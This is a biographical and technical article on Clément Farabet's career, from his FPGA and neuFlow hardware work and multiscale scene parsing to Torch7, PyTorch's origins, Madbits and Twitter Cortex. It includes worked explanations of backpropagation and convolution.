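# Clément Farabet: from Torch and scene parsing to Google DeepMind

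## The career in outline and what a convolutional network is

Clément Farabet is a computer scientist and a vice president at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He started working on neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, around 2008, when most AI researchers had lost interest in them. Since then he has built chips to run these networks, software to write them in, and company systems for gathering the data they learn from. His career is interesting mainly because it has followed the field's bottlenecks fairly closely, from university to his present job.

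### Dates and places

The earliest technical work on Clément Farabet's website is a July 2007 report written at the University of New South Wales campus in Canberra. It describes a tracking system built inside an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is manufactured. Farabet received a master's degree in electrical engineering from INSA Lyon, a French engineering school, in 2008. The thesis was about a processor for running convolutional networks, and Farabet worked on it at New York University (NYU) with Yann LeCun, who had developed those networks some twenty years before.

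Farabet then stayed in New York. He joined LeCun's laboratory as a research scientist in 2008, according to the author biography in *Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling*, by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2013). The laboratory's project on small, low-power vision hardware began the same year, according to its NYU page. In 2010 he began a doctorate at Université Paris-Est alongside his NYU job.

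Farabet defended his doctoral thesis, *Analyse sémantique des images en temps-réel avec des réseaux convolutifs* (2013), on 18 December 2013, before a jury chaired by Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's pioneers. That date should settle the year of the doctorate, which varies between sources. A speaker biography from USENIX, a computing association, also gives 2013, but LeCun's home page gives 2014 and some profiles give 2010, probably because someone mistook the starting year for the finishing year. Officially, Laurent Najman, an image-segmentation specialist at Paris-Est, directed the thesis and LeCun sat on the jury, but both USENIX and Farabet describe the two as joint supervisors.

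In 2014 Twitter bought Madbits, an image-search company Farabet had co-founded. In LDV's *Lessons from Commercializing AI Research, Starting Deep Tech Businesses*, a 2023 interview with the investor Evan Nisselson, Farabet recalls spending two years building the technology first, so the company probably overlapped with the end of his doctorate. He led an AI group at Twitter for almost three years, which puts his move to the graphics-chip maker NVIDIA in 2017. His farewell post dates from November 2022. His website lists six years at NVIDIA, which looks like rounding up. After a break of a few months, he joined DeepMind in 2023. This may have been a return of sorts, since he also remembers working for DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as a doctoral student.

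Much of this later chronology comes from Farabet himself, though other sources support it at a few points. *Convolutional Nets and Watershed Cuts for Real-Time Semantic Labeling of RGBD Videos* (Couprie, Farabet and colleagues, October 2014) gives Twitter as his address. The podcast episode *Google DeepMind's Clément Farabet on AI Reasoning* (Theory and Practice, September 2023) introduces him as a vice president of research at DeepMind.

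### How a network learns

A neural network is made of many units, or "neurons", that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training changes only the weights. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the period, describes the procedure for a network that reads handwritten digits. The weights start out random. The network runs on an image that a person has labelled, such as a "2", and the training program strengthens the connections that push the output towards "2" and weakens those that push it towards other digits.

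To adjust a weight in the right direction, the program needs a single number that measures how wrong the output is. In a simple case, a unit has one weight of 0.5 and applies no further function. The input is 2 and the correct output is 3. The unit produces 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases, is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, a slightly larger weight gives a smaller error. The program moves the weight a small step against the gradient, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which makes it 0.9. The output is then 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44.

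Real training does this for every weight at once, over thousands or millions of examples. The gradient is hard to find for a weight deep inside the network, because changing that weight affects every layer after it. Backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, works backwards from the last layer, using the chain rule from calculus to get each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it.

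### Sliding a filter over an image

A convolutional network adds a restriction on how the units connect. Each unit in a layer looks only at a small patch of the image, and all the units that make up one output map use the same weights. That shared set of weights is a filter. Farabet, LeCun and colleagues (2011), in *Large-Scale FPGA-based Convolutional Networks*, write the operation out in full; for one input image and one filter it comes to

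$$y_{pq} = b + \sum_{m,n} k_{mn}\, x_{p+m,\,q+n}$$

where $x$ is the image, $k$ the filter, $b$ a learned constant, and $y_{pq}$ the output at row $p$ and column $q$. In words: lay the filter over a patch, multiply each filter weight by the pixel beneath it, and add everything up.

Here is a 3×3 patch of pixel brightnesses, dark on the left and bright on the right, next to a filter that responds to vertical edges:

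$$\begin{pmatrix}10&10&90\\10&10&90\\10&10&90\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contributes −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, so with $b$ at zero the output is 240. On a patch of uniform brightness, the left and right columns cancel and the output is 0. An edge running from bright to dark gives −240. When the filter slides one pixel at a time along an image in which every row is 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, the outputs are 0, 240, 240, 0, with the large values where the filter covers the edge. If the edge moves, the large values move with it. The array of outputs is a feature map, and each entry is a feature of the image at that spot.

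Two more steps normally follow the filters. The first passes each value through a curved function such as tanh, which squashes it to between −1 and 1. Without a curved function, a stack of filters would be equivalent to one bigger filter, so adding layers would gain nothing. Tanh is almost flat at a raw value as large as 240, which is one reason researchers usually rescale the pixels beforehand. The second step, pooling, replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with its average or maximum, so that small shifts in the image matter less. The filters and these two steps make up one stage, and a typical network of the time had up to three. Filters in the second stage slide over the feature maps from the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later stages can respond to parts of objects.

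A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. A 7×7 filter has 49 weights, whatever the size of the image. A 320×240 image has 76,800 pixels, and connecting each of them to each of 76,800 output units would take about 5.9 billion weights. Most of the reduction comes from connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image. If each unit had its own 7×7 filter, the layer would need about 3.8 million weights. Sharing one filter across all positions reduces that to 49. A useful layer has many filters, so actual counts are higher but still manageable.

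A network with fewer weights needs fewer examples to set them. Sharing weights doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, though, because the filter still takes 49 at every position, or 3.8 million in total. One network that Farabet worked on at NYU had 64 filters of 9×9 in its first stage alone. Running that stage on a 320×240 image takes roughly 400 million multiplications, and a robot or a car has to process many images a second.

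### Designed features and learned ones

In the example above, a person chose the edge filter. For most of the history of computer vision, engineers normally designed features by hand like this, and only the last step, a classifier that turned features into a category, learned from data. The best-known design was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. It applies edge filters at several orientations to a small patch, keeps the strongest orientation, and adds up the results over a larger patch to make a histogram of edge directions.

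SIFT therefore has much the same structure as one stage of a convolutional network, with filters, a non-linear step and pooling. In a convolutional network, however, training sets the numbers in the filters. This is useful because nobody has to invent new features for each new kind of input, and the designer can stack several stages without guessing what the middle ones should detect.

At the time, it was unclear whether learned features were better. In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) tested a two-stage network on Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, with 30 training images per category. It classified 65.5% of the test images correctly, matching a popular system based on SIFT. But the same network reached 62.9% with random filters and only the final classifier trained, which weakened the case for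 learned filters. The processing after the filters mattered much more. With plain tanh and average pooling, and without two newer steps (taking absolute values and evening out local contrast), the fully trained network reached only 32.0%.

Thirty images per category is very little to learn filters from, so the test may have put learned filters at a disadvantage. On handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images, the same paper reports an error rate of 0.53%, against a previous best of 0.60%. Still, people who preferred hand-designed features for photographs in 2010 had some evidence for their preference.

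### Neural networks around 2008

That helps explain the field's low standing when Farabet entered it. The Understanding AI history describes an introductory AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater". Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, classifiers with tidier mathematics. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) goes further, describing neural-network methods as long "mocked and ostracized" by the rival symbolic school, which wanted to build intelligence from explicit rules and logic.

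In the LDV interview, Farabet recalls, some fifteen years later, "30-40 people worldwide" who thought that scaling up neural networks would lead to general intelligence. Nobody seems to have counted. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, also describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, with development continuing in a few groups led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Farabet's figure is plausible for the smaller group who expected the networks to grow into general intelligence. It is almost certainly too low for everyone working on neural networks, since the NYU laboratory's page from around 2010 alone lists more than a dozen people on such projects.

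"Backwater" is somewhat misleading, because the networks were in commercial use all along. LeCun and colleagues report that by the late 1990s a convolutional network was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States, and that Google had recently used one to find faces and licence plates in Street View images to protect people's privacy. The doubt was whether the method would also work on ordinary photographs full of different objects, not just on digits and faces.

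### Computing power and labelled data

In 2012, Hinton's group in Toronto entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in the annual competition based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's top five guesses included the correct category 85% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than those of the previous year's winner. Little of AlexNet's design was new. Understanding AI compares it with a network that LeCun described in 1998, which had a similar architecture with seven layers instead of eight, but only 60,000 trainable weights compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

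A network a thousand times larger needs far more arithmetic. AlexNet ran on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many small calculations in parallel. They trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. A larger network also needs many more examples, or it can memorise the ones it has. The competition supplied 1.4 million labelled images. Labelling was slow because people had to do it. Fei-Fei Li's team, which built ImageNet, calculated that student labellers would need more than 18 years. The team finished in two only by hiring workers online.

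Farabet told LDV that in 2008–2010 "we all knew" computing power and good training data were the keys to scaling. Papers from the time support this recollection. In their 2011 chapter, Farabet and colleagues addressed the shortage of both. They proposed a custom chip and estimated that hardware fitted to the task could improve the combination of speed and power consumption by a factor of 100, though they acknowledged that GPUs were cheap, widely available and easy to program. To reduce the need for labelled data, they proposed first training each stage on unlabelled images. ImageNet instead provided more labels, and that approach won in 2012.

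Farabet's later jobs involved the same two shortages, of computing power and training data. NVIDIA sold the GPUs that had made custom chips like the NYU one less necessary, and much of the work there concerned data for training self-driving cars. In the few months between NVIDIA and DeepMind, he started a company to automate the building of training datasets. He told LDV in 2023 that even the leading laboratories still built them largely by hand.

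## Doctoral research: scene parsing and the neuFlow processor

Farabet's thesis has three parts: a convolutional network that works on an image at several scales, a way of choosing among candidate segments of the image, and neuFlow, a computer architecture for running such networks quickly. The first two together form a method for scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel with the category of the object it belongs to.

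### Features at three scales

Labelling a pixel is hard because the evidence for its label can be far away in the image. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a grey pixel, which could belong to a road, a building or a cloud, and only its surroundings show which. An ordinary convolutional network would need very large filters to cover enough of those surroundings. Heavier pooling would also widen the view, but it would make the position of every boundary less precise.

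Their program instead makes three copies of the image, at 320×240 (full size), 160×120 and 80×60 pixels, and evens out the local contrast in each. It then runs the same network, with the same weights, on all three. The network has three layers of 7×7 filters, with pooling after the first two, and produces 256 features at each position. Each feature depends on a 46×46 patch, which might cover a car's wheel on the full-size copy but on the smallest corresponds to 184×184 pixels of the original, more than half the picture's width. Finally, the program stretches the three sets of feature maps to the same size and joins them, so each pixel has 768 features (3 × 256), some describing fine texture and others the broad setting.

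Sharing weights across scales extends the usual sharing across positions. A distant car looks like a smaller copy of a nearby one, so the same filters should be useful for both. Sharing also leaves a third as many weights to learn, which matters when there are only a few hundred training images. Accuracy fell when the team gave each scale its own weights.

To train the filters, the team added a simple classifier that predicted each pixel's category from the network's 768 features, then adjusted the filters and classifier together by backpropagation. After training, they discarded the classifier and kept the features.

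### Choosing a segment for each pixel

A network that labels pixels one at a time tends to leave specks and ragged edges, so a separate procedure uses information in the image about where objects end. It links each pixel to its four neighbours, measures the colour difference across each link, and merges the most similar regions first until one region covers the whole picture. The result is a tree of nested segments. For example, a pixel might lie in a window, which lies in a house front, which lies in a street.

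The program has to decide which of those levels to use. Ideally it would pick a segment that contains only one kind of object. To estimate this, it lays a coarse grid over each segment and keeps the largest value of each feature within each grid cell, which gives a description of fixed length whatever the segment's size or shape. With the 3×3 grid used in the experiments, the description has 9 × 768 = 6,912 numbers. A small neural network converts them into a predicted mix of categories, $d$, having learned from training images to match the true proportions of labels in each segment. The program then computes the entropy of the mix:

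$$S = -\sum_a d_a \log d_a$$

where $d_a$ is the predicted share of category $a$. Entropy is zero when one category fills the segment and highest when all categories have equal shares. Each pixel takes its label from whichever of its enclosing segments has the lowest entropy.

Suppose there are two categories, car and road, and a pixel lies in three nested segments. The predicted mixes, from the smallest segment to the largest, are (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). With natural logarithms, the entropies are:

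- smallest: −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.5 = 0.693
- middle: −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325
- largest: −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

The middle segment has the lowest entropy, so the pixel gets the label "car". The smallest segment is perhaps a patch of grey paintwork that could be car or road, and the largest includes some of the road.

Low entropy only means that the classifier is confident, so a segment it confidently mislabels can still be selected. Even so, selecting a segment separately for each pixel worked better than the usual approach of cutting the tree into non-overlapping pieces, which the team tried in several standard ways.

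### Accuracy and speed

Farabet and colleagues tested the method on three collections of labelled photographs and reported two measures of accuracy. The first is the share of all pixels labelled correctly, which depends mostly on common categories such as sky and buildings. The second is the average of the accuracies for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Collection | Training / test images | Categories | Version | Pixels correct | Average over categories |
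|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Background | 572 / 142 | 8 | Network alone | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| | | | Network and tree | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| SIFT Flow | 2,488 / 200 | 33 | Natural frequencies | 78.5% | 29.6% |
| | | | Balanced frequencies | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Barcelona | 14,871 / 279 | 170 | Natural frequencies | 67.8% | 9.5% |
| | | | Balanced frequencies | 39.1% | 10.7% |

The Stanford collection has 715 images, and the team rotated which ones they held back for testing. The best earlier system had labelled 79.4% of the collection's pixels correctly, and the new method beat it by 0.1 percentage points. That difference is less than one image's worth of pixels across the whole collection, so it is fairest to call the result a tie. The lead was larger for accuracy averaged over categories, where the best earlier figure was 66.2%, but most rivals hadn't reported that measure. On SIFT Flow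 and Barcelona, the method beat the previous best pixel scores by 1.6 and 0.9 points.

The gain in speed was much bigger. The full method took about 1 second per image, while the system that scored 79.4% took between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. The team took the rival systems' times from their published papers and acknowledged that its newer four-core processor might give it an unfair advantage. A better processor could explain a good part of a tenfold gap, but not a gap of several hundred times.

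The result for the network alone is probably the most informative. Without using segments, the network labelled 77.5% of the Stanford pixels correctly in half a second, matching or beating several earlier systems, most of which started from hand-designed features. This is better evidence for learned features on photographs than the 2010 Caltech-101 test, although the earlier systems differed in other ways too.

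The training data remained a problem. "Balanced" in the table means that the training program showed the network every category equally often. On SIFT Flow, this raised the average over categories by 16 points and lowered pixel accuracy by 4. On Barcelona, it lowered pixel accuracy by almost 29 points and raised the category average by only about 1. The team's explanation is that many of the 170 categories had so few examples that the network memorised them. Barcelona was also a hard test because the test pictures were all street scenes from the city, and the training pictures included none.

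The method also assumes that the tree contains the right segments. The tree is built from colour differences alone, before any recognition. If a grey car's doors merge with the road before they merge with the rest of the car, no segment matches the car's outline. The paper acknowledges this and proposes searching several trees.

### What replaced the method

The 2013 journal version partly achieved that. In it, Farabet and colleagues compared several ways of turning the network's features into final labels, including one that picks the best set of segments from a pool of candidates.

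Other researchers were already dropping the segments. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks for Scene Parsing* (2013) describes a network that runs repeatedly, taking in more of the image each time and correcting its earlier mistakes. The network used no segmentation step, and the paper reported the best results to date on both Stanford Background and SIFT Flow. From about 2015, networks that output a complete label map directly became the standard approach. Meta's Segment Anything models, which first appeared in 2023, can outline objects without being limited to a fixed list of categories. Their original training set had about 11 million images, compared with the 572 that Farabet's team used for Stanford Background. The 2025 version can find every object that matches a short phrase. Later systems still learn features from raw pixels at more than one scale, but they no longer use the tree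 built from colour differences.

### From one filter to a grid

One second per small image is still too slow for a robot, and a desktop processor uses too much power for a small drone. Farabet had been working on that problem since his master's degree, before he started on scene parsing.

Convolution is well suited to special hardware because it repeats the same multiplications and additions at every pixel in a fixed order, so most of the work a general-purpose processor does to manage its instructions is unnecessary. Memory is the harder constraint. Farabet and colleagues point out in their 2011 chapter that fetching a pixel from a separate memory chip is very inefficient, so a good design does as much arithmetic as possible on each pixel it fetches. A 7×7 filter, for example, uses each pixel 49 times.

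The NYU designs ran on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that Farabet had already used in Canberra. Each contains tens of thousands of simple logic cells, which engineers can connect into almost any circuit. Recent ones also include ready-made units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. With an FPGA, a university laboratory can build a working processor without paying a factory to make a chip. But by the chapter's estimate, a typical FPGA circuit takes months to design, while a program for a multicore processor rarely takes more than a few days.

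Farabet, Poulet and colleagues described their first full processor in *CNP* (2009). It had 49 multipliers wired together as one 7×7 filter. One pixel entered per clock tick, and short on-chip queues held the preceding rows, so the whole 7×7 patch was available at once and the filter produced one output per tick. At 200 million ticks a second, it could do 9.8 billion multiplications a second. Real networks averaged about 4 billion, because the processor also spent time fetching data and doing other work. On a 7×8 cm circuit board that drew less than 15 watts, it ran a face detector on 512×384-pixel images at 10 frames a second. The same design ran at 6 frames a second on a development kit with slower memory.

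The CNP carried out large operations one at a time, first a convolution, then pooling, then the tanh function. The team's plans for the next version included letting operations feed directly into one another, and this became the central idea of neuFlow.

neuFlow is a dataflow processor. It has a grid of tiles, each with some arithmetic units and a switch that connects them to neighbouring tiles or to memory. Before each operation, a small control processor tells every tile what to compute and where to send the result. Then the data start to flow. A tile works whenever its inputs arrive and pauses when they don't, and the control processor steps in again only when the stream has ended. NYU's *NeuFlow* page notes that this removes the need to store and decode instructions as the data pass through. Culurciello (2010), in a talk by the Yale engineer who worked with the NYU team, put it more briefly: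 "data drives computations, 'for' loops don't exist".

In the chapter's main example, the grid performs a common step in a convolutional network. It filters two feature maps, each with its own 3×3 filter, adds the results and applies tanh. Three tiles handle the three rows of one filter and three more handle the other. A seventh tile adds the two streams, and an eighth applies tanh. All eight work at the same time on successive pixels, so two images stream in from memory and one streams out. A processor that ran these four operations separately, saving each result to memory, would move nine images instead of three.

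The FPGA version was less flexible. Each of its convolution tiles held a complete two-dimensional filter, because fixed wiring left more of the chip for arithmetic. It stored numbers in 16 bits, in steps of 1/256. Recognition rates on three image collections were 85%, 95% and 98%, the same as with full-precision arithmetic.

### Measured and simulated results

Farabet et al. (2011) reported in *NeuFlow* that the system labelled 500×375-pixel street scenes with 20 categories at 12 frames a second. It ran on a Virtex-6, a large FPGA, and consumed 10 watts, about a tenth of what a laptop uses. Farabet, Paz and colleagues (2012) gave a more direct measure of its arithmetic speed in a comparison of two kinds of vision hardware in *Frontiers in Neuroscience*. The same type of FPGA applied sixteen 10×10 filters to a 512×512 image in 5.2 milliseconds. That is about 78 billion multiplications a second,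 each with an addition, or eight times the CNP's peak.

The most impressive figures come from simulation. Pham, Jelaca and colleagues (2012) report in *NeuFlow* up to 320 billion operations a second at 0.6 watts for a custom chip in an IBM manufacturing process. These are "post-layout" results, calculated from the finished circuit drawing rather than measured on a manufactured chip. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, as is usual, the chip would do over thirty times as much work per watt as the FPGA. A large improvement is plausible because custom chips avoid the overhead of reconfigurable wiring, but the exact figure is a projection.

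Clément Farabet says on his website that the last neuFlow board ran his scene-parsing model on high-definition video at more than 10 frames a second. The frame rate fits the 2011 result. Only his own account supports the high-definition part, which is harder to reconcile with that result because even the smaller high-definition format, 1280×720, has about five times as many pixels as a 500×375 image. The later board may have been faster, or the system may have shrunk the frames first.

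Accounts also differ on who led the project. HPCwire (2010) names Eugenio Culurciello, then at Yale, as head researcher, while Farabet writes that he designed neuFlow himself. Both accounts may be fair, since the project was a collaboration between two universities. Farabet is the first author of the 2011 paper, and his publication list includes a patent on the architecture with LeCun as the only other inventor.

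### Why GPUs prevailed

*NeuFlow*, the abstract of a 2010 conference demonstration, describes the processor as considerably faster than GPUs for a fraction of the power. But in the comparisons that Farabet's team published in detail, the GPUs were low-power models of the kind found in laptops. Large graphics cards of the time were much faster, and their power consumption of about 200 watts was acceptable for training a network on a desktop computer.

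Training was probably the decisive issue. Both the CNP and neuFlow ran networks that had been trained on an ordinary computer. They could make a finished network faster and more portable, but they did little for a researcher who needed to train a bigger one, as Hinton's group did with AlexNet. GPUs were also easy to program, so a researcher could try a new idea within days. neuFlow's filter size was fixed in its circuits. When network designers later moved to 3×3 filters, a block of 100 multipliers built for 10×10 filters would have used only nine at a time unless somebody redesigned it. Expanding the hardware wasn't simple either, and required "ad hoc techniques", according to the 2012 comparison.

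None of this solved the problem that neuFlow was meant to address. *YodaNN* (Andri, Cavigelli and colleagues, 2016) still described convolutional networks as dependent on power-hungry processors and GPUs. Specialised chips eventually succeeded on a large scale, most visibly Google's TPUs. Like neuFlow, TPUs pass data through a grid of multipliers, but that idea is older than neuFlow, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence.

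Work descended from neuFlow continued at Purdue University, where Culurciello had moved. *A 240 G-ops/s Mobile Coprocessor for Deep Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Jin and colleagues, 2014) presents a processor named nn-X. Two of its five designers, Culurciello and Berin Martini, had worked on neuFlow. Gokhale and colleagues criticise Farabet's system for depending on a network cable to a host computer, which made it inefficient, and for scaling less well. Their processor put ordinary processor cores on the same chip as the programmable logic. It reached a measured 200 billion operations a second on under 4 watts and labelled a 510×288 road scene in 4.5 milliseconds.

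Culurciello also founded TeraDeep, a start-up that worked on neural-network accelerators. It probably grew out of the Purdue research, which would make it an indirect descendant of neuFlow. The nn-X paper doesn't mention the company, and Farabet names only Madbits from this period in his account of his career. He was connected with nn-X through software, because the Purdue team wrote its demonstration networks in Torch7, which he had helped to create.

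## Software and data for training networks: Torch7, Madbits, Twitter and NVIDIA

Torch7 is a free software library for building and training neural networks. While still working on the neuFlow processor, Farabet wrote it with Ronan Collobert of the Idiap research institute in Switzerland and Koray Kavukcuoglu of NEC Laboratories in the United States. Unlike neuFlow, Torch7 could train networks as well as run them, and a researcher could change a network's design by editing a few lines of code.

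### Tensors, Lua and C

Torch was already about ten years old by the time of Torch7. Samy Bengio (2001) announced the first version in *Torch*. It was a C++ library, written mostly by Collobert, that let users plug small modules together. Torch5's *What's Torch?* describes a later version that paired the scripting language Lua with fast C code. Two of Torch7's main ideas, the modules and the pairing of Lua with C, therefore came before Farabet's involvement. *Torch7* (Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2011) lists two improvements over Torch5: users could switch number formats as they worked, and calculations could run in parallel on several processor cores or on a GPU.

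The library's basic object is the tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A greyscale image is a two-dimensional tensor, and a colour image is a three-dimensional one with separate layers for red, green and blue. Weights and gradients are tensors too, so packages by different programmers can easily exchange data. Collobert and colleagues took the idea mostly from SN and Lush, older programs by LeCun and Léon Bottou.

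A network spends nearly all its running time on a few heavy operations, such as convolutions and multiplying large matrices. Torch7 does these in C, and the researcher writes everything else in Lua, which needs no separate compiling step, so it's quick to experiment. To use a GPU, the researcher converts a tensor with one command, and later operations on that tensor run on the GPU.

Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet acknowledged that Python, the obvious alternative to Lua, had more libraries. Their longer account, *Implementing Neural Networks Efficiently* (2012), gave two main reasons for choosing Lua. It was easier to connect to existing C libraries, and it could run on small devices such as phones and FPGAs, with neuFlow as their example of an FPGA system.

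### One training step

Each Torch7 module can compute its output from its input. Given the gradient of the error with respect to that output, it can also compute the gradients with respect to its input and its own weights. A separate loss module measures the error.

The one-weight unit from the start of this account shows how these fit together. Its weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. One training step makes five calls:

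1. The unit computes its output: 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The loss module computes the squared error: (1 − 3)² = 4.
3. The loss module computes the gradient with respect to the output: 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.
4. The unit computes the gradient with respect to its input: −4 × 0.5 = −2.
5. The unit computes the gradient with respect to its weight: −4 × 2 = −8.

The program uses the −8 to adjust the weight. The −2 has no use here because nothing comes before the unit. In a deeper network, backpropagation passes the −2 to the previous module, which uses it in its own steps 4 and 5.

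Each module's code is independent of how the others work. A researcher can therefore add a layer with a single line, and inventing a new kind of layer only requires writing its three functions. The 2011 paper builds a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 output categories in five lines, although the network has 111,010 numbers to train. By 2012 the library included about 80 modules.

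### Speed

Collobert and colleagues compared Torch7 with Theano, a Python-based rival from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. They used the Theano developers' benchmarks, in which Theano had beaten Torch5. The tests covered three fully connected networks and three convolutional ones. They trained each network on single examples and on batches of 60, using one processor core, four cores or a GPU.

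Torch7 was faster than Theano "on most benchmarks". The paper gives the speeds only as bar charts, so exact ratios are hard to recover. Theano did worst on small networks, probably because Python's overhead takes up a larger share of the time there. The four-core tests somewhat favoured Torch7, since Theano lacked Torch7's method of dividing work between cores. Torch7 couldn't yet run batches of convolutions on a GPU.

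Farabet's software was helping to make his neuFlow processor unnecessary, at least for desktop research. In the paper, the team's convolution code ran at about 200 billion operations a second on a GTX 580, a graphics card for gamers. neuFlow's FPGA managed about 156 billion, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The card used far more power, but the authors found programming it "simpler than expected".

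By 2015 Torch's users included Facebook, Google DeepMind, Twitter and NYU, according to *rnn* (2015), a paper about an add-on for the library.

### Did Torch become PyTorch?

Clément Farabet writes on his website that Torch "later became PyTorch under Soumith's lead". Soumith Chintala, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, became a maintainer of Torch7 in 2014 and helped lead the development of PyTorch. *Machine Learning in Python*, a 2020 survey, described PyTorch as the most popular Python library for deep-learning research.

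The PyTorch team started in 2016 from a copy of Torch7's code, according to Chintala (2023) in *PyTorch's design origins*. They wanted its C routines for tensors and networks, which volunteers had already separated from Lua, and they wanted users to be able to load their old Torch models. They wrote the code for the new design from scratch. Developers later rewrote most of the tensor library too, according to *Machine Learning in Python*, so probably little of the 2011 code survives.

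The most visible change was the language, from Lua to Python. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) note in *PyTorch* that most deep-learning libraries had converged on Python since 2014, and class Torch among those with a "less expressive" language. Torch7's developers had called Lua a "no brainer". Their technical reasons were sound, but Python's much larger community mattered more.

PyTorch also computes gradients differently. In Torch7, someone had to write the derivative for every module by hand, so anyone whose idea didn't fit the existing modules had to derive and debug a new one. PyTorch uses automatic differentiation, which records each elementary operation as the program runs, then goes back through the record and applies the chain rule. The user writes only the forward calculation, with ordinary loops and branches if needed.

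Farabet helped bring this method to Torch. Twitter's *Autograd for Torch*, a 2015 company blog post, credits the core work on the torch-autograd package to Alex Wiltschko, Farabet and Luke Alonso. Models that relied entirely on the package ran at about half the usual speed, while those that still used Torch's standard modules for most of the work typically lost less than 30%. The Twitter team thought the slowdown was worthwhile because they could test new ideas much sooner.

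PyTorch's developers acknowledge the debt. Paszke, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic differentiation in PyTorch*, write that their system was "heavily inspired" by its predecessors, especially Twitter's package and Chainer, a Python library from Japan. In the forum thread *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers*, one of the developers adds Torch7's modules as a third source. But Twitter's package was itself a Lua version of an earlier Python program called autograd, by Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud and Matt Johnson. And PyTorch's version is a "complete re-write", according to an answer in another thread, *Is pytorch autograd a wrapper around torch autograd?*

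The 2017 paper also describes several new features, including a check on operations that overwrite stored numbers to save memory. Suppose y = tanh(x) and x is 0. Then y is 0, and the derivative, 1 − y², is 1. If the program then adds 3 to y in place, the formula wrongly gives 1 − 9 = −8. PyTorch counts the changes to each stored tensor and stops with an error if a value needed for the derivative has changed. The developers also moved the core of the system into C++ because Python was too slow.

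"Became" is therefore a fair description of the user community and the original C code, but it leaves out a good deal about PyTorch's design. None of Torch7's three authors co-wrote the 2017 paper, which has ten authors, or the 2019 one, which has 21. Farabet's best claim to have influenced PyTorch's design is probably torch-autograd, which his website doesn't mention.

### Madbits

Farabet founded Madbits with Louis-Alexandre Etezad-Heydari, another of LeCun's students. The company built a search engine for images and videos. Most large companies at the time could only search the text attached to a picture, such as its caption or tags. Madbits used neural networks to identify what a picture showed, so it could also find untagged pictures. It indexed public social-media posts and people's private photo libraries.

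Farabet told LDV that five people worked in an office for two in a small apartment building on New York's Lower East Side. He had assembled the GPU computer himself, and it knocked out power to the whole building four or five times in six months.

The product never left closed beta, so only invited users could try it. Farabet writes on his website that it "worked amazingly", but there seem to be no published tests. Commercial interest is better evidence. Farabet recalls showing the prototype to executives at five or six large companies and receiving offers to buy the business. Twitter bought it in July 2014 for an undisclosed price. The Next Web's *Twitter increases its focus on photos after buying deep-learning startup Madbits* (2014) quotes the founders' statement on the company's website that they had built the technology "over this past year". The two years Farabet later remembered may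 include work from before they set up the company.

Farabet said the founders gave too much equity to investors, which made an early sale better for him than trying to build the company. He called this one of three or four major mistakes and said that without it he would probably have "tried harder". New investors would presumably have reduced the founders' share further, so the company would have had to grow a lot before they gained by waiting.

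### Twitter Cortex

At Twitter, Farabet co-founded Cortex, the company's deep-learning group. In 2015 the group aimed to build "a representation layer for Twitter", roughly a shared set of learned features describing posts and users that other teams could use. According to an author biography in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (2019), Cortex's platform served recommendations, search, advertising, and the detection of spam and sexual content. Twitter's *Distributed learning in Torch* (2016) announced the release of four of the group's tools, including one for dividing training between machines.

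The filter for sexual images got the most press attention. According to one headline, Twitter's AI "recognizes porn, so you don't have to". Farabet told LDV that the headline was click-bait but the article was "spot on", and that he was glad to have done the work, although the images were unpleasant. Nicolas Koumchatzky, who had come from Madbits, also led a Cortex project to classify broadcasts on Twitter's live-video service, Periscope, as they happened, according to Weights & Biases' *Machine Learning in Production for Self Driving Cars*.

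At least five members of Cortex left in November 2016, VentureBeat reported. They included Ryan Adams, Hugo Larochelle, Jasper Snoek, Kevin Swersky and Alex Wiltschko, who had all joined after Twitter bought the start-up Whetlab in 2015. Wiltschko had been a main author of torch-autograd, and Adams had worked on the Python library it copied. Farabet left in March 2017 to become NVIDIA's vice president of AI infrastructure. Koumchatzky took over Cortex, then joined NVIDIA in 2018.

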